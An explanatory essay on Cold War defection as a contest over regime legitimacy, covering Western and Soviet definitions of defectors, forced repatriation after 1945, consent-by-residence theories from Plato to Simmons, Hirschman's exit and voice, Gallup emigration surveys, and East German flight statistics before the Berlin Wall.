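# Cold War competition for defectors as a contest over regime legitimacy

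## Who counted as a defector, and why did governments care?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and between their allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In the Soviet bloc, communist parties ruled alone and ran most of the economy. The countries aligned with the United States had market economies. Most of those in Western Europe and North America were democracies, but many elsewhere were dictatorships. Leaders on both sides told their citizens and the rest of the world that their system was better, so people who abandoned one side for the other mattered to them in a way that ordinary migrants did not. Such people were usually called *defectors*, meaning people who left one side without permission and whom the other side received as having changed sides.

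Several nations were split between rival governments. The victors of 1945 occupied Germany in four zones. In 1949 the American, British and French zones became the Federal Republic of Germany (FRG, or West Germany), and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic (GDR, or East Germany). Soviet and American troops divided Korea when Japan surrendered, and by 1948 it had two governments. In China the communists won the civil war in 1949, and the Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan but continued to claim to rule the whole country. Vietnam had a communist North and a Western-backed South from 1954 until the North won the war between them in 1975. Each pair of governments disputed the right to speak for one people, so anyone who left one side for the other was also choosing between their claims.

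The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 was the first large war between the blocs. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, and the GDR closed its last open border by building the Berlin Wall in 1961. Relations eased in the 1970s, and in 1975 thirty-five governments signed the Helsinki Accords on security and human rights. Relations worsened again around 1980. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, Germany reunited in 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

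### One flight, several names

An emigrant is anyone who moves abroad to live, and the word implies nothing about the government left behind. A refugee needs protection from persecution. "Escapee" was the official American term in the 1950s for a person who had fled a Soviet-bloc country, as in the US Escapee Program. "Defector" came into regular use only in the late 1940s; until then British and American officials mostly wrote "deserter". The historian Erik Scott, interviewed by the University of Kansas for *Book exposes complex motivations of defectors during Cold War* (2023), defines defectors by their unauthorised exit and gives little weight to their arrival elsewhere.

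American officials used a narrower definition. The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, set it out in a directive, *Exploitation of Soviet and Satellite Defectors Outside the United States* (1950). The blog Cold War Vignettes reproduces the definition in *HARVARD and CABEZONE, two early Cold War CIA Projects* (2022). A defector had to have escaped Soviet-bloc control, or be outside it already and unwilling to go back. The person also had to be of particular interest to the US government, as a source of information and as material for psychological warfare. By this definition, a cipher clerk who escaped would be a defector but a farmhand would not.

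Officials could also start with a use for someone and then consider whether that person counted as a defector. In January 1950 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinated the country's intelligence work, considered a Foreign Office letter about whether it could classify three Russian refugees in Germany as defectors. The label would make it easier to bring them to Britain, where the BBC's Russian Service could use them as broadcasters.

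Soviet officials counted people as defectors whether or not they were useful, because Soviet law made it a crime to leave the country or stay abroad without authorisation. The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept a printed book of wanted people. Riehle's *The “KGB Wanted List” and the Evolving Soviet Pursuit of Defectors* reconstructs it from two editions. The book lists sailors and tourists who had failed to go home as "traitors to the homeland", alongside foreign agents and men who had served in German police units during the war. The 1979 edition included the ballet dancer Rudolf Nureyev. Of the 475 available entries from the 1969 edition, 287 recorded a court sentence, and 227 of those were death sentences. Soviet courts passed most of them before 1956, usually on soldiers and intelligence officers, who were out of reach.

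The word "defector" fits people who moved from West to East less well. *The Defector Study* reports that when a US congressional committee asked the CIA for the names of people who had defected to the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1964, the agency supplied 380 names of Americans who were in the country in those years. In *Soviet Defectors*, Vladislav Krasnov, a Soviet journalist who had defected in Sweden in 1962, objected to calling Westerners defectors, because a Westerner who could not stand capitalism had only to buy a one-way ticket. He was right about civilians, but an American soldier who crossed to the other side broke the law just as a Soviet soldier did.

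### From forced return to asylum

Five years before the American directive, British and American soldiers were forcing Soviet citizens onto trains home. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Camp for “Displaced Persons” from the Soviet Union (1945-46)*, the Allied armies that entered Germany in early 1945 found some 6.5 to 7.5 million displaced persons in what became the western zones. These were foreign civilians, many of them forced labourers. The armies also held Soviet prisoners of war, including men who had put on German uniform, some by choice and some to escape camps where prisoners were starving.

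On 11 February 1945, at the end of the Yalta Conference, the United States and Britain each signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on returning one another's liberated citizens. *The Forced Repatriation of Soviet Citizens* (Dismukes, 1996) notes that neither agreement had a provision about people who did not want to go. The wording was therefore vaguer than a University of Nottingham briefing paper on repatriation suggests when it describes the signing as consent to compulsory return. Each army undertook to keep the other's citizens in separate camps until it handed them over, and both Western governments read this as covering the unwilling. They had already been acting on that reading for months. On 31 October 1944 the British had shipped more than 10,000 people from Liverpool to Murmansk, a few of them by force.

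The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, asked where else such people could go, and wrote, "We don't want them here." American negotiators worried more that Stalin might be slow to release American prisoners in German camps that the Red Army was about to overrun. In Washington, the attorney general, Francis Biddle, held that the old rule of asylum should protect even men who were technically traitors to their own government, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, feared that the United States would share the blame for a massacre, but they lost the argument. In early 1945 a reluctant Soviet citizen had very little to offer that Western governments wanted, and keeping him might put a great deal at risk.

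Dismukes reports that the Western command delivered 2,034,000 people to the Soviet Union between May and September 1945. Few resisted at first, which she attributes to the operation's scale and speed. Ziemke (1975), in the Army's official history, *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946*, also found that surprisingly many went without open resistance, even among those who had served in the German forces. Persuasion and ordinary intimidation had failed to move the people who remained by the autumn. General Eisenhower, the American commander, stopped using force and asked Washington for a ruling.

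Under the policy of 20 December 1945, which Ziemke sets out in his chapter *Winter*, troops were to use force to send back people who had been Soviet citizens on 1 September 1939 if they were men captured in German uniform, members of the Soviet armed forces who had never been discharged, or people the Soviet side could show, case by case, had willingly helped the enemy. Everyone else could go or stay. A month later, American soldiers tried to load 399 former Soviet soldiers onto a train at Dachau, but the men refused to leave their barracks. After the American soldiers used tear gas, they found that nine men had hanged themselves and two had stabbed themselves to death. Another twenty went to hospital with self-inflicted wounds. In February the Army loaded 1,590 more at Plattling, and five killed themselves. The last of these operations took place in 1947.

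Soviet officials screened returnees for collaborators in "filtration camps". *Repatriation*, from Munich's Nazism documentation centre, nsdoku, puts the number sent on to forced labour in the hundreds of thousands. The number who escaped return is much less certain. Dismukes estimates 500,000 and credits much of this to soldiers who looked away or forged papers. The Army counted just under 38,900 Soviet citizens left in the American zone in late 1945, so her estimate can be right only if most of the 500,000 were living elsewhere or had hidden their nationality.

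Western policy was already changing in response to refugees who were mostly not Soviet. By November 1945 between 300 and 400 people a day were entering the American zone from the east, most of them Polish Jews fleeing the new post-war order. Army headquarters in Germany cabled Washington that the arrivals included people persecuted for their race, religion or politics, as well as people seeking a less harsh economy or a climate friendlier to private enterprise. In a letter that Ziemke quotes, the War Department's civil affairs chief gave the department's view that the Army should not refuse a haven to the persecuted "simply because their persecution has been at the hands of other than Nazi oppressors". On 22 December, two days after the ruling on forced return, President Truman ordered consulates near the camps to start issuing immigration visas. The order could admit only a limited number,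 since the yearly quotas for the eastern European countries concerned came to barely 13,000 places.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948 with the Soviet bloc abstaining, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own country. It also gives a right to seek asylum from persecution, but no right to enter any particular foreign country, and it did not bind governments. The 1951 Convention relating to the Status of Refugees did bind the states that joined it. It defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who cannot or will not rely on its protection because of a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. At first the Convention covered only people who became refugees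 because of events before 1951, but a 1967 Protocol removed that limit.

The Convention's strongest rule is *non-refoulement* (from the French for driving back), which bars a state from returning a refugee to a territory where his or her life or freedom would be threatened for one of those reasons. The rule makes an exception for people who endanger the host country's security. Under such a rule, the officers at Dachau would have had to ask what each man would face if he were sent back. Poverty is not part of the definition, and Scott sees the defector's legacy in this view of refugees as people who make a political choice. According to the Wilson Center's summary of his book *Defectors*, he also argues that the two superpowers eventually colluded in policing the routes that defectors used.

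### Four things a government could want

By 1950 British and American officials had nearly the same policy on defectors. They valued them for intelligence and propaganda, and no longer saw them mainly as an embarrassment between allies. Riehle (2020), in *Early Cold War Defectors, 1947–1951*, counts twenty-two Soviet intelligence officers who defected in those years and benefited from the shift. In its January 1950 directive, the National Security Council reasoned that protecting people who fled persecution accorded with "the best U. S. tradition" and that welcoming defectors served national security. A second directive, *Exploitation of Defectors and Other Aliens Within the United States* (1950), divided domestic work on defectors between the FBI, for internal security, and the CIA, for foreign intelligence. The Council returned to the subject in *United States Policy on Soviet and Satellite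 Defectors* (1951).

A receiving government could want four things from a new arrival, the first being labour, including skills. *An American "Foreign Legion"* (Schroeder, 2025) examines how Truman's officials recruited former soldiers, experts and refugees from Germany and Eastern Europe to do research for the armed forces, gather intelligence and help with psychological warfare.

Defectors' intelligence value came from what they already knew. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet military intelligence officer, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in 1945 with knowledge that was valuable whether or not he ever worked again.

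A government could also gain from denial, which meant depriving its rival of a resource even if it had no use for the resource itself. State Department planners described one version of this in *Utilization of Refugees from the Soviet Union in US National Interest* (1948). They reasoned that if more of the Soviet elite defected, the rulers would grow suspicious of everyone, denunciations and repression would multiply, and the whole system would become less inventive and less productive. They hoped this would do much more damage than the loss of the defectors' own work.

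The fourth thing is evidence that one's own system is better. The same planners thought that desertions helped "to explode the Soviet myth", above all when the refugee could tell his story. They credited Gouzenko's testimony and the memoir of Viktor Kravchenko, a Soviet official who had refused to go home, with appreciably blunting Soviet propaganda. They added that desertions by the elite did this best. A defector's value as evidence therefore depended partly on his rank, but he did not have to be employable, and many were not. Riehle finds in *Everybody Needs Help Sometimes* that Soviet intelligence officers arrived with few skills suited to civilian jobs and often had only their story to sell. Western governments sometimes backed the people who helped them publish it.

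The four motives explain the episodes of the following decades much better when they are considered separately, and a government's conduct gives some clue to which motive it had. If it wants labour, an ordinary emigrant with the same training will do as well. An intelligence service has reason to hide its source, at least until it has checked what he told it. If the aim is to deny the person to a rival, it is achieved once he has left, whatever happens to him later. A government that wants to use him as evidence against the rival regime needs an audience. These aims could conflict. The Hoover Institution, which published Krasnov's book, presents it as a complaint that Western governments too often treated defection as a secret matter for bureaucrats, and so helped Soviet officials to keep it quiet.

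### Why people left

Krasnov believed that people defected from East to West mainly for reasons of conscience. Historians who have since read the files give a more mixed account. Scott, who spent ten years in twenty archives working with declassified KGB and CIA papers among others, was surprised by how many reasons had nothing to do with ideology, such as family trouble and drink. *Soviet Defectors in Germany after World War II* summarises the work of Benjamin Tromly, who found that many defectors were fleeing punishment at home and that Western living standards attracted many others. KGB investigators had every reason to record defectors as drunks, which is a reason to distrust their files. Tromly's findings avoid this problem because he worked from the files of the CIA, which had every reason to prefer defectors of principle.

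Early counts of defectors need similar care. In 1949 a Russian émigré bulletin in New York reported more than 20,000. That October a British intelligence officer told another émigré that there were very few in the British zone. His remark was recorded in a private letter, but no one has found it in an émigré newspaper. In 1950 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* printed a figure of 800 to 900 army deserters, citing a leader of an organisation that was distributing leaflets urging Soviet troops to desert.

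Governments still used defectors as proof. What American officials called "defector exploitation" needed a story of flight from captivity, and a man escaping a court martial could supply one. Defectors were often lonely afterwards. Some spent years in the camps, some killed themselves, and some returned despite the penalties. Ivan Ovchinnikov, who had trained at the Soviet army's elite language institute, went back in 1958 after three years in West Germany. The Australian Book Review, reviewing *Cold War Exiles and the CIA*, used the same verb for his return, writing that he "defected to the Soviet Union".

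## Does leaving a country show that its government lacks legitimacy?

American officials who publicised a defector's story left their audience to conclude that the government he fled had no right to rule him. That conclusion could be about legitimacy in either of two senses. A government's *normative* legitimacy is its actual right to rule. Its *perceived* legitimacy is the belief, among its own citizens or foreign audiences, that it has that right. The sociologist Max Weber used only the second sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, he thought that every system of authority rests on such a belief, and that an order people believe in is more stable than one they obey out of self-interest or habit. So even a ruler with no right to rule has a practical reason to want people to think he has one.

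Emigration may be a clue to what people thought of their government, and news of it may change what other people think, so it can bear on perceived legitimacy. It bears on normative legitimacy only given a theory of where the right to rule comes from. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory, for instance, a government has authority over people if they act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A mass departure might prompt someone to check whether a government passes that test, but it could not settle the matter. Emigration would count directly on the theory that governments rule by consent and that people consent by staying.

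### Consent by staying

In *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage from Plato's dialogue *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and a friend has urged him to escape. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing with him. They tell him that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his goods and move to a colony or a foreign city. Whoever stays, they say, has entered "an implied contract" to obey the city or convince it that its commands are wrong. Socrates had left Athens only for military service and for one trip to the games at the Isthmus. He could also have proposed banishment as his penalty at the trial.

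In this argument, staying implies consent. The Cold War argument was that leaving implies the government has no right to rule, but that does not follow. A tenant who gives notice ends the lease without implying that the landlord never owned the house. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws while doing so, even someone who lodges there for a week or travels on the highway. A landowner who has given only this tacit consent may sell his land and join another commonwealth, which ends his obligation. But Locke did not think that living quietly under a country's laws made anyone a member of its society. Membership required an express promise, which a person could not withdraw unless the government collapsed or ended his membership. An emigrant is therefore either using a liberty he always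 had or breaking his word, and neither shows that the government lacks legitimacy. For Locke, a government lost its authority if it violated natural law, whether or not anyone left.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), argued against the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that staying can express consent only if a person believes he has a choice, and nearly everyone born under an established government believes that he owes it allegiance by birth. The poor also have little choice about leaving. Hume compared a peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who "must leap into the ocean, and perish" if he wants to leave the master's command. He added that some princes forbid their subjects to leave, citing the emperor Tiberius and the old rulers of Muscovy, who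 punished foreign travel with death.

Hume did allow one good case of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country whose government and laws he already knows. If he was right, immigrants give a government better evidence of consent than natives do, because they had to choose. He added that rulers depend less on a settler's allegiance than on a native's, and that the settler's former ruler still claims him as a subject. Soviet courts made the same claim two centuries later when they sentenced absent defectors to death.

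Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, considers whether a state could reform itself so that staying would amount to consent. It could put the choice to every citizen through a formal procedure that made the choice clear, invited dissent and set a deadline. But in his view, silence counts as consent only if dissenting is not very difficult and does not have extremely harmful consequences. The philosopher Joseph Tussman had argued that the unpleasantness of emigrating need not make the decision to stay any less voluntary. Simmons replies that a state could help the poor to emigrate, but that most people value home, family and friends above everything else and cannot take them along, so for most of them emigration would be a disaster, "if only a small one".

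Simmons also distinguishes the act of consenting from an attitude of approval. People can consent to something they detest or approve of something they never consented to, and only the act of consenting can create an obligation. This is a problem for using emigration as evidence of a right to rule, since a count of departures could at most measure people's attitudes.

Most political philosophers have accepted these criticisms, though Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends the old view. He describes a sign at a port terminal in Barbados telling visitors that by entering they consent to a search. He walked in to reach the town, not to consent to anything, but thinks he consented anyway. He argues that people need not know that staying counts as consent, if they could reasonably have been expected to know. He answers the objection that leaving is difficult by relying on the view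 that an action can be free even when the person could not have done otherwise, and concludes that staying is widely voluntary, at least in liberal democracies. If that is right, even someone behind a sealed border might be staying freely, provided she would have stayed anyway. But nobody could tell her apart from a neighbour who would have left. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut, and a sealed border seems to be strong evidence against it.

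### Exit, voice and foot voting

The economist Albert Hirschman, who was interested in how departures affect the organisation left behind, named two active responses to discontent: *exit*, which means leaving, and *voice*, which means complaining from within in the hope of improvement. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) applies both to governments. Hirschman expected the two to work against each other, because people who can leave have less reason to risk trouble by protesting (*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, 1970). A government might therefore welcome some emigration, since the people leaving are its critics. Emigrants also do not necessarily intend their departure as a comment on the government. Hirschman wrote that the people whose moves populated the United States had no thought of improving the communities they left and soon stopped caring what happened there.

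The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one, whether to leave or stay and whether to speak or keep quiet. People can protest as they leave, or stay and say nothing, so low emigration without protest might reflect either contentment or fear. The simple version of Hirschman's theory also did not fit East Germany in 1989, where mass flight and mass demonstrations grew together and jointly brought down the government. Hirschman revised his account to allow for this in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993).

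In *Free to Move* (2020), the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that "foot voting", or choosing a government by choosing where to live, gives people more political freedom than the ballot box does. One ballot almost never changes the result of an election, so a voter has little reason to study the issues. People deciding where to live get what they choose, so they have a strong reason to learn about their options first. If Somin is right, a migrant's choice may be a better informed judgement than a vote.

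Something close to this ideal has existed. Hirschman quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families left a chief if he was too demanding, kept too many women for himself or failed to find food when it was scarce, and joined a band they thought was better run. Leaving was easy and the bands lived in much the same way, so a departure was fairly clear evidence of dissatisfaction with the chief.

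Hirschman objected that differences in income and wealth make people's ability to vote with their feet very unequal in modern societies. In American cities, where racial discrimination made this inequality worse, those who could leave did, and the rest stayed in the ghettos. Somin can point to the millions of black Americans who left the segregated South, most of them poor, as evidence that people with little money can leave too. But they were moving within one country and needed no permission to enter Chicago. An international migrant must also find a government that will let him in, so the number of arrivals partly measures the host country's policy. Even where money and visas are no obstacle, migrants weigh wages, relatives, language and weather as well as the government, whereas voters are choosing only a government.

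### A rule for deciding to leave

A simple rule shows why this matters. Let *G* be the income a person expects to gain by moving. Let *V* be the difference in how he or she values the two regimes, put into money: the most income the person would give up to live under the other government if everything else were equal. Let *C* be the cost of leaving, which includes the journey, the loss of home and friends, and the risk of punishment. The person leaves if

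*G* + *V* > *C*.

Suppose a country has one million adults, all with the same *G* and *V*, and their costs of leaving are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If *G* and *V* add up to 20, the fifth of adults whose cost is below 20 will leave. Sealing the border adds 150 to everyone's cost.

| Invented case | Income gain (*G*) | Regime difference (*V*) | Cost of leaving (*C*) | Number who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
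| Wage gap alone | 20 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 200,000 |
| Dislike of the regime alone | 0 | 20 | 0 to 100 | 200,000 |
| Strong dislike, lower wages abroad | −10 | 30 | 0 to 100 | 200,000 |
| Wage gap alone, border sealed | 20 | 0 | 150 to 250 | 0 |
| Dislike alone, border sealed | 0 | 20 | 150 to 250 | 0 |

The number of emigrants depends only on the sum of *G* and *V*, so even an accurate count can't show how much of that sum is political. A rival government could present all three open-border outflows as a rejection of the regime, while the regime could attribute them all to higher wages abroad. If the border were sealed, the regime could present the zero outflow as proof of loyalty.

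### Telling the motives apart

People who leave at a material loss are the most direct evidence. In the third case every emigrant takes a cut in income, so something other than pay must have motivated them, though not necessarily the regime. In practice *V* includes everything the income figure leaves out, such as a fiancée abroad, the hope of a better life for one's children, or the fear of punishment that drove many of the defectors Tromly studied. Defectors who feared punishment need not have had any view about who should govern.

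Movement in the opposite direction is also informative. If a resident of the richer country in the wage-gap case moves to the poorer one, she loses 20 in income. If the move costs her another 10, she must value something about the poorer country at more than 30. A steady flow from the richer country to the poorer one, excluding people who are rejoining relatives or going home after failing abroad, therefore suggests that some people prefer the poorer country's system.

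Who leaves also matters. A pensioner whose pension would be the same in either country has no wage to gain. She stays if only wages matter, but if dislike of the regime is the motive, she leaves when her cost of leaving is below 20. If wages are the cause, the emigrants should be mostly of working age and from the occupations where the gap is widest. If dislike of the regime is the cause, they should also include pensioners, members of persecuted churches, and people who were doing well at home. This test fails when a government ruins people for political reasons, because a farmer whose land the state has confiscated has both lost his income and acquired a political grievance.

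Separating *G* from *V* in the Cold War raises a deeper difficulty. A communist government owned most of the economy, set wages, and told its citizens that socialism would make them prosperous. Someone who left for better pay might well have been judging the government by its own promise. Calling such people economic migrants weakens the claim that they were choosing freedom, but it does not rescue the government's reputation.

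A government that forbids leaving evidently expected to lose more people than it was willing to lose, but the ban does not reveal why they would have gone. Hume thought that a prince whose subjects were seized with a "frenzy of migrating" would restrain them to prevent depopulation, and would do so with "great reason and justice". Such a prince wants to keep labour and tax revenue, and he would want this even if every would-be emigrant admired him. A sealed border makes the total number of departures nearly worthless as evidence, but it makes each escape more telling. In the example, someone who accepts a cost of 150 for a wage gain of 20 must put *V* above 130. However, people prepared to run such risks are unlikely to be typical of those who stay.

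### Hidden preferences

Fear also affects what people say. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. A citizen who hates the government applauds it at a rally, and his neighbours, who hate it too, take the applause as genuine. Hume had earlier described part of this, writing that even the men who carry out a usurper's orders may wish for his fall, but "their ignorance of each other's intention keeps them in awe".

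Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Ten citizens might all want a change of government, but only one of them is willing to protest alone. Each of the others will join once enough people are already protesting. If the second citizen needs to see two protesters, he stays at home and the protest ends with one person. If he needs to see only one, he joins, which is enough for a third citizen who needs two, and so on until all ten are in the street. The two cases differ only in how many protesters the second citizen needs to see, and an observer could not have detected that difference before the protest.

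Departures can reveal discontent that citizens have kept to themselves, because leaving is harder to fake than public support. People who see thousands of others go learn that their own discontent is common, and some who remain may then risk a protest. This is one explanation of how exit and voice could reinforce each other in 1989. It also gives a government a reason to conceal or stop emigration even if it does not need the emigrants' labour.

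### Asking people whether they want to leave

Surveys can reach people who have not moved. Gallup asks adults around the world whether, "ideally, if you had the opportunity", they would like to move permanently to another country. This wording removes much of *C*, such as the visa and the border guard, but not the loss of friends and family. Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* gives the results for 2025, from more than 144,000 interviews in 140 countries. The share of adults who said they would like to move was 16% from 2021 to 2024 and 15% in 2025, which projects to about 900 million people. The 2025 share was 33% in sub-Saharan Africa, 25% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 21% in the European Union.

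Wanting to leave a country is much easier than leaving it, and Gallup warns that the answers do not measure intentions. The estimates for China date from 2023, when Gallup last asked the question there. The question also misses people who want to move within their own country. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Migration in a warming world* (2026) calls such moves the more common response to hardship in many places. Where people fear the authorities, some will presumably give an interviewer the safe answer.

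The American results come closest to supporting a political explanation. About one in five Americans said in 2025 that they would like to leave for good, a larger share than worldwide, although most of them could not expect to earn much more abroad. Gallup's *Record Numbers of Younger Women Want to Leave the U.S.* reports that people who disapproved of the country's leadership were 25 percentage points more likely to want to leave than people who approved. Between 2008 and 2016 there was hardly any gap. But a citizen can dislike a president without doubting his right to govern, and the gap has risen and fallen with the party in office. Confidence in institutions is closer to perceived legitimacy. Americans with less confidence in the government, the courts, the military and elections were consistently more likely to want to leave. Among women aged 15 to 44, Gallup's index of that confidence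 fell from 57 in 2015 to 40 in 2025, while the share who wanted to emigrate rose from 10% in 2014 to 40% in 2025. These are correlations, and another factor could explain both.

The wish to leave Ukraine fell as life there became far more dangerous. Gallup's *Desire to Migrate in Ukraine Hits Record Low* puts the share who wanted to emigrate at 35% in 2021 and 9% in September 2022, seven months into the Russian invasion. Dustmann, Frattini and Piovesan (2026) calculate in *Four Years On* that the departure of people who already wanted to go could explain only part of the fall. Before the war, 35% of 41 million residents would have been about 14.5 million people. About six million left. Even if all of them had already wanted to emigrate, 8.5 million who wanted to go would have remained in a population of 35 million, or about 24%. The survey found 9.5%, and the figure was still below 15% in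 2024.

Dustmann and his co-authors suggest that the invasion strengthened national attachment, that people expected life to improve, and that many now saw going abroad as temporary shelter. None of these is quite the same as believing in the government's right to rule, since people may rally to a country without admiring its government. In Myanmar, by contrast, the share of people who wanted to leave quadrupled after the 2021 military coup, according to Gallup's *Migration* page, but the country was also close to collapse, so both terms of the rule had changed at once.

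Gallup's *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces*, by Ray and Pugliese, estimates how each country's population would change if everyone who wanted to move in or out could do so. On data from 2023 to 2025, Canada's adult population would grow by 225% and that of the United States by 37%. Ghana, where governments regularly lose elections and hand over power, would lose 67% of its people aged 15 to 29. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, yet would-be migrants in South Asia name it as their preferred destination about as often as they name the United States.

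## Why did East Germany build the Berlin Wall?

Most people who tell Gallup they want to leave their country never do, but until August 1961 leaving was unusually easy for East Germans. West Germany was richer, shared their language and treated them as its own citizens. Van Melis and Bispinck (2006), in *Republikflucht*, point out that someone who went west neither entered a foreign culture nor gave up the protection of a state. The host country's admission policy therefore distorted emigration figures, as a measure of how many people wanted to leave, much less than usual. Between 1949 and 1961 some 2.7 million people left the GDR, about 15% of its 1949 population. On 13 August 1961 its government closed the last open border to stop more people from leaving.

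### Two counts of the same exodus

Both German governments kept count, and German History in Documents and Images' *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)* sets their figures side by side.

| Year | West German count | East German count | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 129,245 | – | Founding of both states |
| 1950 | 197,887 | – | |
| 1951 | 165,648 | 135,767 | |
| 1952 | 182,393 | 135,988 | Closure of the inner German border; start of the drive for socialism |
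| 1953 | 331,390 | 270,440 | June uprising |
| 1954 | 184,198 | 173,279 | |
| 1955 | 252,870 | 270,115 | |
| 1956 | 279,189 | 316,028 | New East German army |
| 1957 | 261,622 | 304,957 | Stricter passport law (December) |
| 1958 | 204,092 | 194,714 | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin (November) |
| 1959 | 143,917 | 120,226 | |
| 1960 | 199,188 | 181,473 | Forced collectivisation of farms |
| 1961 | 207,026 | – | Closure of the Berlin border (August) |

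Over the ten years that both counts cover, the Western total is 2.20 million and the Eastern total is 2.10 million, a difference of less than 5%. In single years the percentage gap is wider, and it changes direction. The Western count was 61,000 higher in 1953, and the Eastern count was 43,000 higher in 1957.

The two governments counted different things. The Western figures cover people who asked for recognition or temporary accommodation within six months of arriving, so they miss anyone who moved in with a relative and never applied. That may be why Limbach (2011), in *Unsettled Germans*, puts the total at more than three million. The Eastern figures come from police records of people who had gone missing. Van Melis and Bispinck found that inexperienced clerks compiled these records, and that offices often noticed a departure only weeks or months later, when they tidied their card files.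 The police listed authorised moves separately, 41,185 of them in 1955, but adding those would widen that year's gap.

The two series still rise and fall together. The East German figures come from internal working papers that nobody meant to publish, so the match is good evidence that West Germany did not invent the exodus for propaganda. American officials were less careful with their figures. TIME's *The River Flows West*, published in the mid-1950s, reports a State Department calculation that 1.8 million people had fled west since the middle of 1950, while "only a handful" had crossed to the communists. The West German register shows 1.3 million for all of 1950 to 1955, and East German records show more than 80,000 people moving east from 1951 to 1953 alone.

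### Who left

About half of those who left East Germany each year from 1952 to 1961 were under 25, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Age Distribution of Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone*. The share aged 65 and over rose from 1.4% in 1952 to 9.4% in 1959. Their motives may not have been political, since East German officials complained that West German offices were luring people with promises of pensions.

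That complaint appears in *Report by the Commission on Questions Concerning Republikflucht* (1956), available from German History in Documents and Images. The commission was reporting to the Politburo, the leadership committee of the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED). *Republikflucht*, "flight from the republic", was the official word for leaving without permission and deliberately resembled the German word for desertion. The commission found that total departures rose by 56% between 1954 and 1955, while departures by people aged 18 to 25 doubled. The number of engineers who left rose from 805 to 2,028, and teachers from 1,498 to 2,223. Only 290 doctors left in 1955, but a district could not replace a doctor quickly. Those who left that year also included 8,421 members of the SED and 25,237 members of its youth league. TIME's *Run, Do Not Walk* (1956) adds 2,553 policemen. Hardship is a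 less likely motive for people with careers in the party or the police.

The commission blamed a West German plot to drain the GDR of skilled people, and listed sixteen failings that had helped the plotters. They included shortages, poor housing, low wages for some groups, "soulless" officials, illegal acts by the authorities, and citizens' feeling that they had little influence. The remedies it proposed were mild by comparison: politer officials, more open-air dancing and film shows, an illustrated women's magazine, and a realistic novel about the evils of leaving.

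Soviet bloc officials disagreed about why people left East Germany, much as later historians have. In 1957 the GDR's State Planning Commission objected to the word *Republikflucht*. It argued that most people who left had no quarrel with the political order and went for family or economic reasons, so they were migrating, not fleeing. In August 1958 Yuri Andropov, who then ran the Soviet party's relations with other ruling communist parties, wrote to his Central Committee that East German leaders were attributing the departure of educated people to West German living standards, but that reports from the refugees themselves suggested their motives were more political than material. Harrison found the letter in the Moscow archives (*Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'*, 1993). Andropov's explanation is more credible than the planners' because he was writing in secret to his own superiors and his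 explanation, unlike theirs, did not spare the regime embarrassment.

### Why the route ran through Berlin

In May 1952 the GDR closed its border with West Germany, using fences, guards and a restricted zone five kilometres deep. It could not do the same in Berlin. The four victors of 1945 still shared responsibility for the city, and about half a million people a day crossed between the Soviet sector and the three Western sectors, many of them on the underground or the city railway. An East German who reached West Berlin could fly on to West Germany.

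For some years, East Germans could also leave legally by visiting West Germany on a travel permit and staying there. In 1954 the East German authorities issued 2.25 million permits and refused 1,880. In the first quarter of 1956 they refused 64,161, about one application in five. A stricter passport law followed in December 1957. Total departures fell, but each restriction on other routes made the open city of Berlin more important. Harrison reports that the share of refugees leaving through West Berlin rose from 60% in 1957 to well over 90% by the end of 1958.

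### How West Germany received them

West Germany was at first reluctant to take in people who left East Germany. In 1950 about one worker in ten had no job, and the country was already housing nearly eight million Germans expelled from further east. People called the newcomers "illegal border crossers". A law of August 1950 set up an emergency reception procedure that required arrivals to apply for permission to stay. It guaranteed permission to people who had fled a danger to life, limb or personal freedom, or who had other compelling reasons. The authorities turned down many applicants in the early years but generally did not send them back. In 1953 the Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the grounds for refusing people who could support themselves.

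Most applicants went through one of three camps: Giessen and Uelzen in West Germany, or Marienfelde in West Berlin, which opened in 1953. Staff registered them and checked their health, and Allied intelligence officers questioned many of them about conditions in the East. A commission then heard each case, and successful applicants were assigned to one of the federal states. Van Melis and Bispinck found extensive papers from Marienfelde in the files of the East German secret police. Informers had evidently smuggled them out.

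Before the Wall, the West German government treated the influx from East Germany as confirmation of its own legitimacy, although its officials recognized barely a quarter of arrivals as political refugees. The rest still had the ordinary rights and social benefits of West German citizens. The recognition rate is a poor measure of how many arrivals disliked the East German regime, because a person could detest it without being in personal danger.

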